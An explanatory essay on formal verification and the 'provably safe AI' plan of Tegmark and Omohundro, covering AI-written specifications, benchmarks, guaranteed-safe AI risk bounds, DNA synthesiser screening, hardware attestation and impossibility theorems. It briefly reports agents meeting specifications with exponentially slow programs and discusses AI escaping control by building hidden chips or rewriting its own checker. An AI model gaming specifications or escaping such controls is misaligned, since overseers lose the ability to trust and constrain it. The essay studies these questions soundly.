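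They also show that a small error in a specification can let a wrong program pass. Suppose a program should return "true" if a list was in order before someone moved a block of items from the front to the back, and "false" otherwise. A draft specification requires that if the program returns "true", the list has this property. A program that always returns "false" satisfies that requirement. The specification should instead require the program to return "true" if and only if the list has the property.

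Feng and colleagues catch such errors by taking an input with a known right answer and searching for a different answer that the specification would also accept. For the list 1, 2, 3, the search immediately finds "false". This works well when each input has one right answer, but it helps less with something like a route planner, where many answers are acceptable and the specification has to separate the good ones from the bad.

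People also leave out requirements that seem too obvious to mention, such as finishing in a reasonable time. *P³* (2026) reports that AI agents sometimes meet a specification with a program whose running time grows exponentially with the size of its input. The proof is valid, but the program might not finish in anyone's lifetime on a large input. An AI looking for the program that is easiest to prove has an incentive to write such a program, even though a programmer who knew what the software was for probably wouldn't.

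Early results were poor when AI had to write the specification too. *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gave models 154 plain-language tasks from a competition for human experts. The best model passed 3.62 per cent at the first attempt and 9.37 per cent after four rounds of feedback. A pass meant only that the verification tool reported no errors, which could happen with a vacuous specification. By 2026, Feng and colleagues' system was writing specifications with the intended meaning for 97.4 per cent of the tasks in one of the Lean test sets, though these tasks were much simpler.

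### Whole programs and the Signal project

Real software consists of many functions that depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) turned 43 existing software projects into Lean tasks with a total of 2,705 specifications, and gave AI agents 90 minutes for each project. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications but completed only 27 of the projects. Ten projects were too hard for every agent. Stronger models have come out since the study appeared in August, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now.

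The best agent left 16 projects unfinished, and nine of them still had more than ten unproved specifications. These specifications tended to depend on the same few missing facts about how the parts of the program fit together, and more attempts at each separate proof would not have supplied those facts. In the projects that agents completed, typically over 70 per cent of the proof text went into general results, most of which the agents could reuse for other specifications. Agents also settled on their code early and seldom changed it when they got stuck on a proof.

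AI did worse in Tan's test on curve25519-dalek, a real cryptography library written in Rust and used by the messaging app Signal. A verification project had translated parts of the library into Lean and proved them correct. Tan took 190 of the project's theorems, removed the proofs and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on 30 of the theorems. It proved three unaided and five when it could query Lean's tools. A more elaborate system, which broke each proof into smaller goals, had proved two, but its run was unfinished when Tan wrote up the results. The five successes cost about $42 each in model fees, whereas Yao's ten-call test cost about 25 cents per task solved.

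In November 2025 Tegmark said that his team was verifying Signal, which would be "the first ever formally verified messaging app". The Lean work that Tan described in May 2026 had reached the library's core arithmetic and its operations on elliptic curves, the mathematical objects behind its encryption. The project had left out or rewritten some of the Rust code because the translation tool could not handle it reliably. A mistake in the arithmetic could undermine the security of every message, so it is a sensible place to start. But a messaging app also has to manage keys, store messages, deal with unreliable networks and show the user the right conversation, each of which needs its own specifications.

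### The Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, AI has gone much further. In August 2025 Seed-Prover, one of the best systems, could prove 78.1 per cent of a collection of past olympiad problems, which come from competitions for talented school pupils. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that he found it with Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*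 (November 2026). A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed the result and the shorter version with his own computer checks, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

No person could have read the original proof, but accepting it didn't require trusting the AI that helped write it. Tegmark's 2023 proposal relied on accepting proofs in this way, and his prediction that AI would transform theorem proving has come true.

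What the AI had to prove, however, fits on one line. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, written ζ, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that for every complex number s:

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½.

Mathematicians have had 167 years to make sure this is the question they want answered, and Lean's library already contained a definition of ζ. Newer mathematics can be much harder to state. Tan cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a recent theorem in Lean. A team of experts needed a month just to write down the key statement.

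A large program needs many such statements, and they have to be correct as a set. Projects in Vero average 63 specifications each. These specifications haven't had a century of study, and they have to change whenever users want the software to do something new. Ye and colleagues reviewed every one by hand and still missed errors.

Better provers can help with some of these errors, because it can be a theorem that no program could meet a specification or that two specifications contradict each other. Ye and colleagues let agents submit such proofs and used them to correct their own tasks. These proofs don't expose omissions. The Cowbell Packing specification was consistent and easy to satisfy, so no theorem could have shown that its author wanted more than a non-negative number.

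## Would such proofs keep a powerful AI safe in the real world?

The gap in the Cowbell Packing specification did no harm, but Tegmark and Omohundro want people to rely on specifications for their survival. They subtitled their 2023 paper "The only path to controllable AGI". They asked whether survival was worth spending $1 trillion, or $50 trillion. World output that year was about $105 trillion.

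### The "only path" argument

Their argument starts from the completeness theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1929. Logicians call any structure in which a set of axioms is true a "model" of those axioms. The theorem states that whatever is true in every model has a proof from the axioms. So if D is the formal description of a computer and S is a safety property:

if S has no proof from D, then S is false in some model of D.

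In general, that model may be an exotic structure that resembles no real computer. But Tegmark and Omohundro point out that even the largest computers have a finite number of states. A complete description of a finite machine fits only that machine, so the violation must be something the machine can really do. They argue that a sufficiently powerful AGI may find the violation, and that a malicious one will use it.

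For a finite machine, one can see this without Gödel. If the machine must never enter a certain bad state, one can list every state it can reach in one step, then in two, and so on until no new states appear. If the bad state is on the list, the route to it is an attack; otherwise, the list proves that the machine can't reach it. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, so the list may be far too long to write down. A shorter proof may exist, as it did for addition, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one. When an AI searches for a proof and fails, the system may be unsafe, or there may be a proof that the AI couldn't find.

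A possible violation can also be too unlikely to matter. Nobody can prove that an intruder will never open a lock with a 128-bit key, because the intruder might guess the key. But the chance is about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ per guess, so the lock is still good. Its owner needs a proof that the chance is tiny, and Tegmark and Omohundro list proofs about probabilities among the problems researchers still have to solve.

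They accept that a system could be safe even if nobody has written down the proof, but they object that people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate. This is a good reason to want proofs, and it makes proof the only guaranteed route to safety almost by definition. It does not establish their stronger claim that provable safety is probably the only way to avoid existential risk. Proofs also don't remove the need for evidence, because only measurement can show that D describes the actual machine.

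### From certainty to a bound on risk

In May 2024, David Dalrymple, Tegmark and others restated the plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and the specification sets out which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

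The guarantee can be a probability, and it can cover a whole set of world models in case nobody knows which is correct. For every model w in the set, the proof shows that:

probability of an unacceptable outcome, according to w ≤ ε

An absolute proof of safety is the case where ε is 0. Now let δ be the probability that none of the models fits the real world well enough. The proof gives no protection in that case, so the most it can support is:

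total risk ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the total could be as high as about one in a hundred. Better theorem provers can reduce ε but not δ.

The paper argues that a world model need not be complete, in response to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The model has to be reliable only where the specification depends on it, and it can err on the side of caution, as when an engineer assumes that every lorry on a bridge is overloaded. The paper also says there may be other routes to safety, a more modest position than "the only path". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda that Tegmark co-wrote, includes the approach but says that such world models "remain challenging to construct".

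### Specifying harm and modelling the world

Critics point out that no engineered system today comes with a proof about what it will do in the physical world. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. The proofs ruled out certain bugs in the code but did not cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, mostly for reasons other than software. Developers of self-driving cars also verify parts of the on-board software, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

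Writing the specification may be harder still. To prove that an AI will not kill people, someone has to define a person in terms of what the AI senses and does. Even defining a dog is too difficult, because a colour image 1,024 pixels square consists of 3,145,728 numbers and nobody can write down a rule for which sets of them show a dog. The best definition available is a neural network trained on photographs, so a proof that an AI recognises dogs would show only that it agrees with another network.

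Side effects are hard to rule out even when everything involved is software. A programmer can specify that a program must resist attack, because that requirement is about the program itself. Specifying that it must not damage anything else is much harder. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, so the proof would have to cover the database too. Similarly, a proof that a program stops within a day is no use if the program can exploit a flaw in the operating system to turn itself into a different program.

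Omohundro has replied to these objections in public discussions, mainly by arguing that people can design systems whose safety is provable, so they don't have to verify the world as they find it. He thinks physics is adequate for this. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everyday processes at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves less than ten electronvolts. Engineers have more practical models of fluids, solids and circuits, and some researchers have begun writing models of this kind in Lean.

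Sceptics replied that nobody can calculate everyday events from the fundamental theory, and that the practical models depend on measurements. Omohundro answered that one can prove things about a system without simulating it, and gave the example of a weight on a spring. If m is the mass, k the stiffness of the spring, x the distance from rest and v the speed, then:

m × dv/dt = −k × x

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

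dE/dt = v × (m × dv/dt + k × x) = 0

The energy E never changes, and ½kx² can't exceed it, so the weight never gets farther than √(2E/k) from its rest position. Nobody has to calculate the weight's path to know this. The limit still holds with friction, which only removes energy, but it isn't guaranteed if a hand pushes the weight, and an adversary is more like the hand than like friction.

Nobody knows of a similar conserved quantity for a neural network, or for a person reading its messages. Omohundro agrees that intelligent systems are hard to predict. He would instead limit what they can do, by having trusted devices refuse any action the AI cannot prove is within the rules. He believes coarse rules would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and that the first rules could be digital versions of existing ones, such as the US rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. He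 also wants systems that people can update as knowledge improves, and that detect attempts to push them outside the conditions where their models hold.

In 2024 he cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a mathematician with a PhD by 2026. They were right, but the critics were mainly concerned about models and specifications. The critics argued that experts had already spent millions of hours on models in physics and biology, so an AGI no better than an expert would not transform the work. This is a weak argument about labour, since 100,000 copies of an AGI would do a million hours of work in ten hours. The need for experiments is a better reason for doubt, because the copies would still have to wait for cells to grow.

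### The DNA synthesiser

DNA synthesisers make DNA to order, and terrorists might use one to produce a virus. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that under their plan such machines "would not operate without a proof of safety", and that AI would synthesise only designs that were provably safe for humans. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

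Simulation is nowhere near filling the gap. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which has about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a disease can take years to develop. A simulation also needs an accurate starting point. When scientists at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

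It is much easier to prove that a machine cannot make particular pathogens. If L is a list of forbidden sequences, the specification is:

for every order x that the machine accepts, and every p in L, x does not contain p.

This only requires comparing strings of letters, so nobody has to define harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) gives synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens as an example. Critics who demand a simulated human body are therefore attacking a stronger proposal than this one, although Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 wording gave them reason to. The 2024 paper also describes a more ambitious screening system that would keep the risk of harmful uses below a conservative limit, and that system does need a model of biology.

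The simple proof covers only viruses that someone has listed, but people fear that an AI might design a new one. A regulator could instead let the machine make only approved sequences, which would block new viruses but also any research that needed a new sequence. A rule between these two would require judging whether unfamiliar DNA is dangerous.

### Matching the proof to the machine

A proof about a synthesiser applies to its design, so the buyer also needs to know that the manufacturer followed the design and added no back door. To be certain, an inspector might have to take the machine apart down to its transistors, and that access creates security risks. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware at all. Critics conclude that relying on such proofs would require constant physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

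Cryptography offers a partial answer. A chip can use a stored secret key to sign a statement of which program it is running, and a distant user can check the signature. The user still has to trust whoever made the chip, which is one reason to extend the controls to chip factories, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. They also suggest that devices could destroy dangerous chemicals or organisms when they detect an intruder. This would stop a thief, but they warn that an attacker could trigger it deliberately to disable a device. They list as unsolved the more basic problem of measuring how much a physical device differs from the computation that describes it and turning that error into a limit on how the device can behave.

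These measures work only on machines in the scheme. An AI with capable robots might build its own chips somewhere hidden, which Omohundro has called a potentially huge problem. His intended end state requires every AI to run on one proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before then the most dangerous. He suggests that rival countries might allow sensors on their territory if they had proof that the sensors would report only what a treaty specified, though he says he doesn't yet understand the dynamics very well.

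### Competing with neural networks

Hatfield-Dodds thinks verifying neural networks directly is hopeless, because even a small language model has billions of parameters. He says proofs that treat those parameters as exact numbers are irrelevant, since computers round them. For instance, in standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes to 0. Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid the problem by deploying ordinary code instead of neural networks.

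*Formal Verification is Overrated* also objects to that plan. Hatfield-Dodds does not believe that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what it does best. Tegmark and Omohundro disagree. They cite evidence that older methods beat neural networks at estimating values between known data points in simple cases, but we can learn little from this about translation or conversation.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses an example that supports Hatfield-Dodds. A physicist can usually write a program to steer a rocket, but can't write down how they recognise their own mother. The verified program can do less than the AI behind it, and Tegmark and his co-authors treat this loss as a safety feature, a form of "capability reduction". A company whose rival still sells the full neural network would see it as a handicap, so the plan needs rules that bind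 every company.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that a safe tool would remain a tool. A user could ask it for the best next action in the form of commands for a robot, send the commands, report what happened and ask again. A few lines of code could automate this loop and turn the tool into an agent. A proof that the tool always finds an effective plan would only make that agent more capable. Omohundro's trusted devices could catch a forbidden command to a robot arm, but if the agent acts by sending emails, someone has to specify what a harmful email is.

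The plan would also be hard to start, because it relies on neural networks to discover algorithms, yet chips that run only proved code would not run the training for those networks. One way round this would be to prove instead that nothing leaves the network's container except a finished program with its proof. The proof about the container would have to cover the whole set-up, since in 2026 a configuration error connected Anthropic's test environment to the internet.

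### The impossibility results

Two recent papers build on Gödel and Turing to argue that an AI cannot be both provably safe and fully general. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, consider a system that either answers a question or says "don't know". They call it safe if it never gives a wrong answer, and trusted if people assume it is safe. It counts as AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem a human can provably solve. They prove that no system can be all three.

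Their main example is the question of whether a program always stops. For any system A, they construct a program G that works like this:

1. Ask A whether G always stops.
2. If A answers yes, run for ever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

If A answered yes, G would run for ever and the answer would be wrong. A safe system therefore never answers yes, so G stops. People who trust A can follow this reasoning, but A itself cannot give the right answer. This short version assumes that A always finishes, an assumption the full proof removes.

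The result still holds for finite computers and for probabilistic answers. For any time limit T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that people can easily prove will not stop within T steps, although A would need almost T steps to prove it. Even when they allow A's probabilities to be off by as much as 0.25, there is a program that stops with a probability of at least 0.99 for which A gives no answer.

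A computer that runs only proved programs would find no proof for G and refuse to run it. The refusal endangers nobody, and the only loss is one odd, harmless program. Panigrahy and Sharan's own definition counts "don't know" as a safe answer. Their theorem means that the scheme can't qualify as AGI in their demanding sense, not that it is unsafe. They note that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

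Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues more broadly that no verifier for arbitrary programs can be sound (never passing an unsafe program), complete (passing every safe one) and tractable (working quickly) all at once. He defines a safety property as a set of acceptable behaviours. Tegmark's plan gives up completeness. Gumbau Mezquita discusses proof-carrying code and agrees that checking stays fast, but says the AI cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long.

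One of his theorems even supports Tegmark's case. It shows that for any verifier that passes programs after watching them make no mistakes on a limited set of inputs, one can construct a program that behaves well on those inputs and badly on others. Tegmark makes the same objection to testing, and a formal proof avoids the problem.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers AI that rewrites itself. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether its safety will survive the next rewrite. He concludes that only an AI whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This conclusion is too strong, because a method that fails for some programs may work for others. For example, a chess program could keep rewriting its strategy but have to send each move through a fixed filter that blocks illegal ones. One proof about the filter would then show that the program will never make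 an illegal move, however its strategy changes.

Gumbau Mezquita would reply that such a program is no longer fully general, since it can't rewrite the filter. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that limit by forbidding the AI to write its own proof checker. If it could write one, it would have to prove that each new checker was reliable, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this kind can't prove even its own consistency.

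Refusing to act is safe when someone asks a computer to run a new program, but it doesn't help an aircraft in flight whose AI can't prove that its next manoeuvre is safe. Engineers would have to prove beforehand that a simpler controller could take over from any position the aircraft might reach, and that proof would again require an accurate model of the aircraft and the air around it.
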